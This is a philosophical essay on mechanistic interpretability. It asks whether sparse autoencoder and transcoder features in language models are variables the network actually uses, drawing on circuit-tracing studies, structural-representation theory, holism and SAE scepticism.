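To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a language model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". In small models from the Pythia family, some SAE features seem to help with this in sentences with relative clauses by marking a noun as singular or plural. But many of these features fire most strongly on passages that suggest something narrower than grammatical number. A researcher who labelled the features from those passages would describe their strongest firing correctly but miss how they help the model choose the verb. The same feature may also play different roles in different sentences, in which case no single label would cover it.

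Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use grammatical number to show how to test both whether a network's activations carry information and whether the network uses it. Researchers train a probe to read number off the activations, then remove that information while leaving the rest intact. If the network relies on the information, it should make more errors in subject-verb agreement, and in experiments of this kind it did.

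Millière and Buckner add a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the model's internal state as plural. If changing the state to singular corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from the state misrepresenting the subject's number. This partly meets Ramsey's demand that a representation be able to misrepresent, but we first need a theory of content, such as one based on selection, to determine what the state is supposed to represent.

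Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model learns to tell two kinds of input apart only if doing so improves its predictions. This is a reason to expect the distinctions a network draws to matter to its output, and so to expect firing and use to go together. The reason is weaker for SAE features, because a dictionary could draw distinctions that never helped the network.

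### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present a well-known example of how a model uses features. They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies Texas or has memorised the answer.

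The features in this study come from a cross-layer transcoder, not an SAE. Instead of rebuilding its input, a transcoder imitates a step of the model's processing: it takes the input to an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and learns to produce that layer's output from a few active units. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. Because these features stand in for part of the computation, researchers can calculate how strongly one drives another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ as

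$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all direct paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder weights. For a given prompt, the influences on a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and traced how the groups influence one another. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

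This describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the team tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. The team then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the later steps can take a different state and return its capital, which a researcher could not have learned from a list of texts that activate the Texas features. When the team swapped in places that were not US states, some of the swaps required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fitted the mechanism less well.

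The example was chosen because it worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's for half of a set of test prompts. Transcoder features are also more closely tied to the computation than SAE features, because a transcoder is trained on what a layer does, so a result about one kind of feature need not hold for the other.

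The Dallas features drive the Texas features, but nothing in these experiments shows that a later step in Haiku uses the link between them as part of a map in which Dallas is in Texas. The link has its effect by switching the Texas features on. In the place-cell case, by contrast, choosing a route depends on how the cells are linked. The swap is good evidence that the network uses the Texas features, but it does not show that a relation between features has content of its own.

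### When a match counts

A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things outside so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind, so closeness in activation space could correspond to closeness in time.

Such correspondences are easy to find. Take any three features whose pairwise distances all differ, and any three towns whose pairwise distances also all differ. There is exactly one way to pair features with towns so that the closest two features go with the closest two towns and the farthest two with the farthest two. A larger set of features is harder to match by chance, but someone with a dictionary of millions of features has many more combinations to try.

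*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses matches that are harder to dismiss because researchers cannot choose a convenient pairing. The word "violet", for example, is already paired with the colour violet. Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional scheme for the colours themselves, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which a model's activations follow the order of events in time or the positions of places.

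Williams argues, however, that a match like this could have two other explanations, neither of which involves representing the world. The match may be a coincidence that explains nothing about the model's behaviour, or the model may match something else that happens to resemble the world. For example, people use words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that tracked only the statistics of colour words would also match the colours. The significance tests count against pure chance, but they do not rule out a match that arises indirectly in this way.

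In Williams's view, a correspondence grounds content when the system exploits it. This requires causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing responds to the relation between the internal states. Shea uses the colour of neurons as an example of a correspondence that fails this requirement. If neurons differed slightly in hue, one could match their hues to things in the world, but no process in the brain responds to differences in hue.

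Exploitation also requires success relevance, which means that the system does better at its task because its internal relations match the outside ones. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids would have no effect on how well the frog catches flies.

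For causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that a model answering a question about Poland's capital adds a vector to its activations, after which its output changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model processed other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often raised the capital's rank among the candidate words without putting it first.

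Adding a fixed vector does not by itself make a model sensitive to a relation. Williams suggests that the model might compute the offset from France to Paris in its prompt and apply it to Poland, which would count as such sensitivity, but he says this is speculative. Evidence about offsets also would not settle whether models are sensitive to distance in general, because each relation needs its own test.

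Success relevance depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, decides between these tasks by looking at what the model's training rewarded. He allows that a model trained only to predict text might still exploit a match with the world as a step towards its predictions.

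### Attention and the dot product

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, discusses sensitivity to relations in terms of the models' architecture. Attention heads move information between tokens in a language model. A head turns the current token's activation vector into a query $\mathbf{q}$ and the vector of each token it can attend to into a key $\mathbf{k}$, then scores each pair by the dot product $\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}$. The information it moves to the current token comes mostly from the tokens with the highest scores.

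If the query and the key are both $(1, 0)$, the score is 1. If both turn by 90 degrees, to $(0, 1)$, the score is still 1. If only the key turns, the score falls to 0. The score therefore depends on the relation between the two vectors, and neither determines it alone. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses the text so far into a single vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of two tokens, so it cannot use the distances between them.

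Mallory thinks a language model contains several kinds of vehicle, including directions in activation space and the distances that attention heads compute, and that not all of its states are structural representations. The arbitrary numbers that stand for tokens, for example, are separate signals like Revere's lanterns. Other states form what Shea would call an organised family. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are just analogue ones, like the column in a thermometer but often with more dimensions. Mallory replies that adding dimensions to a medium need not add any operation that is sensitive to them. He thinks a computation makes a representation structural by acting on the relations between its parts.

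The relation an attention head reads is not simply the angle between two features' decoder directions. A head first multiplies the activation vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ of the two tokens by learned matrices, so the score is really $\mathbf{x}^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{y}$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the two matrices. Suppose that

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ get a score of 1, while two copies of $(1, 0)$ get 0. A chart that placed a dictionary's features by the angles between them would show the first pair as unrelated, even though this head responds to that pair.

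Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked out which relations between features a head does respond to. The earlier graphs, including the one for Dallas, had taken the attention patterns as given and could not explain them. This time the team used SAEs. If one SAE rebuilds both tokens' vectors, with activations $a_i$ on the query side and $b_j$ on the key side, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

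$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_j + \text{terms for the offset and the reconstruction error}$$

They tried this on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that fetch the name attend to "Sally" partly because features active there, which represent the name of an aunt or uncle, pair with features on the query side. When the team removed these aunt-or-uncle features from only the keys used to compute the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

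With "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairings of features contributed. A query-side feature for "Mary" matched a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", and query-side and key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. The cross-pairings, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contributed little. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, likewise find that high scores arise when query and key features align within small subspaces, so a head can respond to one way in which two tokens match and ignore the others.

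This is direct evidence that the network's computation depends on relations between SAE features, which is the causal half of Williams's condition. It is less clear that the relations represent anything. A plug fits a socket because of how their shapes relate, but the fit doesn't represent a relation between two other things. Similarly, the match between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'" may send the head to the right place to copy from without representing a relation.

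### Holism and the countability of features

Holism about meaning is the claim that expressions mean what they do because of their relations to many or all other expressions in the language. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that this is the picture of meaning that language models suggest, but does not claim that it must be true. Models place words with similar meanings near one another, although the coordinates differ from model to model. On this picture, two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

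SAE features seem to offer a rival explanation. Perhaps the vector for "king" is a sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and is close to the vector for "queen" only because the two share some of these features. Word meanings would then consist of basic parts, and the relations between words would follow from those parts. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view.

An SAE's decoder rebuilds each vector by adding features together, but successful reconstruction is not enough to establish the composition view. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be duplicates, and we could recombine them to rebuild many different words. The strips are parts of the printed words, but we can't use them to work out what the words mean. People can often interpret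 features, unlike the strips, and Grindrod counts this in favour of the composition view.

He then considers the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where only four features contribute noticeably on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. One fires on forms of "grow", one on verbs ending in "-ing", one on words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and one on verbs involving parts of the body. The "grow" feature supplies almost all of the core meaning, so the word's meaning has barely been broken down. A random sample of 25 features from a Gemma 2 model includes features for roofing materials, air conditioning systems and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. None of these looks like a basic ingredient of other words' meanings. The largest dictionaries also have more features than there are words in the vocabulary, so there is no pressure to find a small stock of basic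 meanings.

Grindrod concludes that features have the same status as words. They are extra nodes in the same network of similarities and, like words, have neighbours with related meanings.

It is still hard to see how features could form a network of separate nodes, because they are directions in a continuous space, with infinitely many more directions between any two of them. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing. Templeton and colleagues' features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together, but we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature between them, let alone one halfway between salt and air conditioning. Holism can accommodate the meaningful features as long as they are countable.

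The answer relies on intuitions about meaning, and Grindrod allows exceptions for matters of degree, such as how tall someone must be to count as tall. Features arranged in a circle or curve, along which a quantity varies smoothly, may also be exceptions.

Unlike Williams and Mallory, Grindrod does not require the network to use the relations he describes. His account could be correct for a model in which no later step compared one feature with another. And a model could use a few relations between features without every feature getting its meaning from its neighbours.

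### What each version needs

Williams proposes testing whether a model exploits a match between its activations and the world by changing how close that match is. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the pattern of word use differs from the true pattern of capitals. A researcher could adjust a layer's activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

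Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, then shifted the activations away from the city's true position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activations towards the true position helped only a little. As Williams points out, Chen and colleagues did not test the rival pattern of word use. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text.

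Interventions on pairs of features have already shown sensitivity to relations that attention heads compute, though only in a few prompts. A case for structural representation would need a relation that comes in degrees. Moving two features closer together, by the head's measure of closeness, should change the output as would be right if the things they represent were more closely related.

To support the claim that a feature gets its content from how the model uses it, researchers need to show that interventions on the original model have effects that fit the proposed content, as the California swap did for transcoder features. The effects should also hold across many prompts, since a feature's role may change from one sentence to another.

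Millière and Buckner mention a familiar worry about conceptual role semantics, a view related to holism on which a concept's meaning is its role in inference. The worry is that changing one part of the network could change every meaning in it. This is more serious for features than for words, because a language model's vocabulary is fixed, while a researcher chooses how many features a dictionary will have, and adding features can give the old ones new neighbours. Unless a feature keeps roughly the same neighbours across dictionaries of different sizes, its meaning on the holist view will depend partly on which SAE a researcher trains.

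## The view that features come from the dictionary, not the network

A feature can fire on one kind of text, have a clear label and sit among neighbours with related meanings, yet match nothing that the network's later layers read. SAE sceptics think this happens often, because training rewards a sparse and accurate description of activation vectors, regardless of how the network uses them. On their view, dictionary features describe regularities in the activations, and we need separate evidence to show that any of them is a network variable.

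### Giraffes and fat giraffes

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrates the worry with an imaginary network that draws animals. When a user asks for a giraffe, the first thirty layers turn the request into about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers. These later layers have no variable for "giraffe", only geometric procedures that work the same way for any setting of the fifty numbers.

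If a researcher trains an SAE on the later layers' activations, using requests to draw far more than fifty kinds of animal, Bushnaq expects the features to be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and in a larger dictionary perhaps "fat giraffe". Each request concerns one animal, so a dictionary of animals needs only one active feature per request. These features would look excellent by the tests described so far, because the giraffe feature, for example, would fire on requests for giraffes and little else.

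The researcher might conclude that the network stores a thousand animals in superposition, and would then struggle to predict what it can do. If someone set the fifty numbers to values that describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained none. The researcher would not expect this from a catalogue of familiar animals.

More generally, Bushnaq argues that the variables a computation can use most efficiently tend to be active together. Temperature and volume can take almost any pair of values, so we can describe much about a gas with just these two numbers. The sparsity penalty disfavors such a description because many of its parts are active at once.

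A common reply is that language models, unlike the animal-drawing network, do thousands of different things, only a few of them on any given passage. A model doesn't need the height of an animal to complete a line of computer code. The variables for drawing animals may all be active during drawing, but they are inactive the rest of the time, so they are sparse over the whole training text. A dictionary also has limited room. Using a thousand features for animals leaves fewer for everything else, so fifty attributes that fire together may be a better use of the space. This is a good reply for small dictionaries. But larger dictionaries have more room, so whether an SAE finds the attributes or the animals could depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

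Bushnaq has also described a harder case, in which the animals and the attributes are *both* network variables. Some parts of a language model might read an "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read a "furry" direction to work out that someone with an allergy may be in trouble. If each animal's direction is a particular mixture of attribute directions, one can write the activation vector in two ways:

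$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i\,\mathbf{f}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} a'_j\,\mathbf{f}'_j$$

Here the $a_i$ are the animals' strengths and the $a'_j$ are the attributes' strengths. A dictionary that contained both sets at their true strengths would reconstruct $2\mathbf{x}$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$. Halving every strength corrects the reconstruction, but then no feature's activation equals the quantity that any part of the model reads. A mechanism that responds to exactly an elephant's mixture of attributes depends on the elephant, and a researcher who looked only at attributes would find that mechanism hard to recognise. This holds even if, as some object, the elephant is not a separate variable because it has no direction beyond its attributes.

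### Colour and shape

A smaller example shows where the preference for combinations comes from. In the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind imagines a model that represents nine objects, each combining one of three colours (red, blue or green) with one of three shapes (circle, triangle or square). Smith calls a direction in activation space an atom. Six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, can describe all nine objects with two atoms active at a time. Nine atoms, one per object, can do it with one active.

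Let the six colour and shape directions have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and let each property have strength 1 when it is present. A red triangle then has the activation vector

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{t}$$

The six-atom dictionary rebuilds this vector with two activations of 1, so its sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. The nine-atom dictionary has a single direction for red triangles, which is $\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{t}$ scaled to length 1, or $(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{t})/\sqrt2$. It rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ with one activation of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the nine-atom dictionary's loss is about 29 per cent lower. It remains lower if the activations shrink to the values that minimise the loss.

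The reduction in penalty grows with the number of properties. An object with $m$ such properties incurs a penalty of $m\lambda$ as a list and $\sqrt{m}\,\lambda$ as a single combination. But the number of combinations grows much faster. Ten properties with three values each need 30 atoms as a list and 59,049 as combinations, so a dictionary of moderate size would have to leave many combinations out.

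*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the research organisation Apollo Research, gives a version of the argument that applies even when the SAE has no room for extra atoms. With two colours and two shapes, an SAE needs four atoms whether it has one for each colour and each shape or one for each combination. The combinations give a sparser code, since each object activates one atom instead of two. An SAE with four atoms can therefore learn the combinations even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately.

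Smith compares the endless addition of atoms to Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who invents a separate name for every number and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. Real dictionaries do replace broad features with narrower ones as they grow, but the calculation alone doesn't show how often the narrower ones are combinations of this sort.

### Structure that the network ignores

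*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of the vectors at some layer, from features of the model, which are network variables. The two can differ even when no properties are combined.

One of the post's examples is a layer of ten neurons that has learned to compute $x^2$. Each neuron applies a ReLU to a multiple of $x$ plus a constant, and the next step takes a weighted sum of the ten results. That sum depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. The other nine dimensions are by-products, but they also vary in an orderly way with $x$. An SAE trained on the ten activations would return several directions, and probably none of them would be the one the next step uses. To find that direction, a researcher has to look at the next step's weights.

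Activations also inherit structure from the data. If two inputs to a network always fall on some complicated curve, anything computed simply from them will too, even if the network treats the two as unrelated. Researchers can get some idea of how much of what SAEs find comes from this structure by training them on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the scores researchers use to judge how well an automatic explanation predicts a feature's firing do not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

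An earlier, informal test on Pythia-70M was more favourable to SAEs. On inspection, the features from the randomised network looked much worse than those from the trained one. Most of the randomised network's features showed no pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token. The two findings are compatible if single-token features, which are trivial to explain, raise the random network's scores. In that case, a high score is poor evidence that the network has learned anything, though the kind of feature that produces the score may still be informative.

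The post's proposed remedies all use information about the model's computation. Transcoders do this to some extent, since they learn to imitate a step of the model's processing. Another possibility, which Apollo Research was pursuing, is to break up the model's weights directly and see which directions the resulting parts take as input.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

How much these problems matter depends on how much of a network one expects a dictionary to capture. Smith separates two hypotheses that researchers often treat as one. The weak hypothesis is that a network represents some or many of the variables it uses as directions in activation space, and the strong hypothesis is that it represents all or nearly all of them this way. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis, but successful examples, however many, do not establish the strong one.

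Much SAE research also assumes that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without knowing the rest of the network. Smith's counterexample is a program variable that counts how many times a loop has run. The variable corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at those would struggle to interpret it. A network could store variables like this as directions.

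If the strong hypothesis and the assumption of single meanings were both true, a large enough dictionary would describe a model completely, and we could check the model's safety by going through its features. Smith doubts this mainly because of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A system can have knowledge, in the sense that it reliably acts on that knowledge, even if no part of the system explicitly represents it.

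Some knowledge has to be a disposition to act correctly rather than an inner representation. A chess player may picture the board, but then has to choose a move on the pictured board, which is much the same problem. If every choice required consulting another inner representation, the process would never end, so at some point the player must be disposed to move correctly. A network might likewise move knights legally through the joint effect of many small mechanisms, with no direction that represents the rule. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, can choose one move over another because it scored better in a search through possible continuations, and there may be no internal state from which one could read the reasons.

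This affects what a missing feature means. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary lacked features for many of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name. Inferring that a larger dictionary would contain them assumes that a model's knowledge of a borough must take the form of a direction. If some of that knowledge is tacit, a larger dictionary will still produce more features, but not necessarily the missing ones.

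In a later review of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that the title should have said "is wrong". If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith now thinks this regress is probably fatal to versions of the strong hypothesis in which each feature has a single meaning. Smith also thought the strong view had become much less common by the time of the review. People still valued SAEs as approximate tools for exploring a model, without claiming that SAEs had found its true variables.

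### The shape of a concept

An SAE's design also limits which concepts can have a feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each design suits concepts of a certain shape. A ReLU feature applies a threshold to a single dot product, so the vectors on which it fires all lie on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If low, medium and high temperatures lie in order along one direction, any threshold that includes "medium" also includes "low" or "high", so no single ReLU feature can fire on "medium" alone.

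JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has a learned threshold, have the same limitation. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of the most active features fire, so whether one fires depends on the others, and the region where it fires can have a more flexible shape. But that number is the same for every input, which is a poor fit if some concepts vary along one dimension and others along many.

In one experiment, Hindupur and colleagues made a two-dimensional dataset of point clusters, each representing a concept. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin, but not those close to it. The team trained four kinds of SAE on the points at a range of sparsity levels. They scored the features by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

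The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the other points. On a cluster that a line could not separate, they scored at most 0.5, the score of a feature that fires on the whole cluster and on twice as many points outside it. TopK's best features scored rather poorly on both. The fourth design, SpaDE, which the team had built for such cases, scored 1 on both. A SpaDE feature responds to how close the input is to a learned point, so it can fire inside a cluster and not outside it.

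The clusters were artificial, but Hindupur and colleagues found related differences between the designs in a small language model and an image model. If different designs return different features from the same vectors, at least some of the difference must come from the designs. SpaDE, like the other designs, relies on an assumption, in its case that distance separates concepts, and it showed signs of splitting one of the clusters in two. The experiment does not show that SpaDE's features are the network's own, because the team placed the clusters itself and no later computation used them. It tests whether an SAE can find structure in activations, not whether a network uses that structure.

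### Features as cases

Someone can accept most of the sceptic's argument and still think combined features are useful. Lawrence Chan, who formerly worked on mechanistic interpretability, used to argue as Bushnaq does but has since defended a more pragmatic position. He imagines researchers studying how a network classifies twenty pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. They could describe the network with two variables, colour and shape, which may be what it actually computes with. They could also use four features, one for each kind of object, or twenty, one for each picture. All three descriptions can account for what the network did with those pictures.

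Chan describes a spectrum of what SAE features might be. At one end, features are memorised cases. In the middle, they perform case analysis, dividing inputs into groups whose members the network treats alike. At the other end, they are computational primitives, the basic variables of the network's algorithm. He thinks it plausible that an SAE would move towards memorised cases as it grew.

Software testers already use case analysis. They divide inputs into groups that the program should handle in the same way, then test each group rather than every possible input. A researcher studying a model's response to adversarial inputs can do the same if the model's internal activity is similar within each of four groups of inputs but differs sharply between them. This works whether or not the model has a variable for each group. Even memorised cases may be the right description of some knowledge,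 such as celebrities' birthdays, which a model can hardly work out from anything else.

A pragmatist still needs some way to decide how fine the cases should be. Without one, a dictionary with a feature for every passage would be hard to rule out, since it would be as sparse as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the grain by description length. Imagine sending activation vectors to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each vector, one has to say which features are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

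$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of picking one feature out of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries usually reduce $L_0$ but increase this cost, so the shortest message for a given accuracy tends to come from a dictionary of intermediate size.

In the paper's example, an SAE trained on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 65 of its 25,000 features active per token. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, though the reconstruction misses 7 per cent of the variance. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would take about 2,006 bits by the formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The SAE's dictionary, which lies between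 these extremes, gives the shortest description whichever figure is used.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and the widest contained what looked like whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that could belong to several digits, which is roughly how a person might divide them.

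Description length can also help decide when "A and B" deserves a feature of its own. Suppose A and B are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a feature's entropy to measure the average number of bits an ideal code would need to report whether the feature is on. If A and B occur independently, reporting them separately takes 0.94 bits per input, and reporting "A only", "B only" and "both" as three features takes 0.95. If A and B occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, the three features take only 0.69 bits. The three-feature version is sparser in both cases, but it gives a shorter description only when A and B usually occur together.

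This test does not favour colour and shape as separate features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* says that the combinations also have the shorter description there, and the formula gives the same result. With 7 bits for each strength, two atoms out of six take about 19.2 bits, and one out of nine takes about 10.2. A cleverer code could use the fact that exactly one colour and one shape are always present. It would need $\log_2 3$ bits to name each, which adds up to the $\log_2 9$ bits needed to name one object out of nine, so it would at best produce a tie. Description length depends on the statistics of the activations, which can be the same whether later layers use colours, shapes or whole objects. Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves do not guarantee that an SAE's features are the system's true underlying factors.

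### Inputs unlike those tested

Chan concedes that if an SAE's features differ from the variables the network uses, algorithms built on the features will probably generalise differently from algorithms built on the variables. The disagreement with the sceptic therefore has practical consequences. A pragmatist can trust a division into cases over the range of inputs that researchers have checked, but a sceptic points out that the network may keep behaving sensibly, or start behaving badly, in a situation that none of the cases covers.

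In the coloured-shapes example, suppose the SAE's training data included every object except green triangles, so that it learned eight combinations. The six-atom dictionary describes a green triangle perfectly, with "green" and "triangle" each at strength 1. The eight-atom dictionary has no atom for it. Its closest reconstruction switches on "green circle", "green square", "red triangle" and "blue triangle", each at about 0.47, and leaves a third of the vector's squared length unexplained. A network that reads colour and shape separately can treat the green triangle as correctly as any other object, but the eight-atom dictionary gives no clear prediction of what the network will do. The reconstruction error gives some warning of this, but it would be easy to miss in dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose reconstructions were already far from exact on ordinary text.

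*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes two standards for explanations. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and an explanatorily faithful one also matches the model's internal steps. A sceptic wants explanatory faithfulness. The paper measures this by how closely the explanation's intermediate activations match the model's over a chosen set of inputs, but both dictionaries rebuild the same vectors for the eight familiar objects, so the measure can't distinguish them on those inputs. Telling the dictionaries apart requires adding new combinations to the inputs or examining how later layers use the vectors.

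In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations of concepts on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. Each input contained a few concepts from a large set, represented in fewer dimensions than there were concepts. The training data might pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the first and third appeared together only in the test. The task was to tell whether one particular concept had a strength above 0.5.

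When given the true dictionary, FISTA, an algorithm that works out each vector's sparse code from scratch, was right about 97 per cent of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. SAEs did much less well, and replacing their encoders with FISTA hardly helped, because many of their decoder directions were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that sparse coding is sound in principle and that the problem is learning the dictionary. An older dictionary-learning method beat linear probes with up to 500 concepts, by 92 per cent to 83, but it also failed as the number of concepts grew. These results support the sceptic's doubts about present SAEs, but they are also evidence against giving up on dictionaries altogether.

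Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent tests on a real language model are consistent with this result, since SAE features carried over to new jailbreaks less well than a linear probe did. But new jailbreaks differ from old ones in many respects, so the tests cannot show whether unfamiliar combinations of concepts caused the gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not repeat their test on a language model because, they note, no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in ordinary text.

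## Whether detectors and structural representations are really different kinds

Several philosophers argue that detectors, such as smoke alarms, and structural representations, such as maps, differ only in degree or not at all once both notions are carefully defined. If they are right, the detector view and the structured-code view may not be the rivals they appear to be, and it may be a mistake to ask whether a feature is a detector or part of a structured code.

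### Two networks that count days

Each argument can be tested on two hypothetical small networks that answer questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" The number of days to add runs from 0 to 6, so there are 49 questions, and both networks answer all of them correctly. In each network, an SAE finds seven features, one per day, and each fires whenever its day comes up.

In the table network, the seven decoder directions are at right angles to one another, so every pair of days is equally far apart. Later layers contain a lookup table with 49 entries, one of which maps "Friday" and "3" to "Monday".

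In the circle network, the directions are evenly spaced round a circle in calendar order. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the direction for day $k$ is

$$\mathbf{d}_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

To add $n$ days, later layers turn the vector through $n$ sevenths of a full circle. Friday is day 4 and sits at about 206 degrees. Three sevenths of a circle is about 154 degrees, so the result is at 360 degrees, which is Monday's position. These layers have no entry for Friday or for any other day. (Some real language models have weekday features that lie roughly on a circle, but both networks here are imaginary.)

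The two sets of features have the same firing record, so any difference between them must lie in their directions or in what later layers do with them. A similar case arose in 1988, when Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Morgan recounts that some of its units responded much like the "edge detectors" of the visual cortex, but an analysis of their role in the network suggested that they were extracting curvature.

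### Oil lights and plant clocks

Morgan argues that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. He starts from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's account of structural representation, which has three conditions. Relations among the states of an internal system must match relations among the states of an external one. Causal influence from the external system must set up and sustain the match. The internal system must also guide behaviour towards the external one.

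Dretske's account of receptors already includes the causal dependence and the guidance of behaviour, and any reliable receptor also has some matching structure. The metal strip in a thermostat changes shape in proportion to the temperature, so its states have the same order as the temperatures. Even a detector with two states preserves a very simple relation. A car's oil light is a measuring instrument just as its fuel gauge is, but it makes fewer distinctions. Conversely, anything that meets Gallistel's conditions responds reliably to something and guides behaviour by doing so, so it also meets Dretske's conditions for a receptor.

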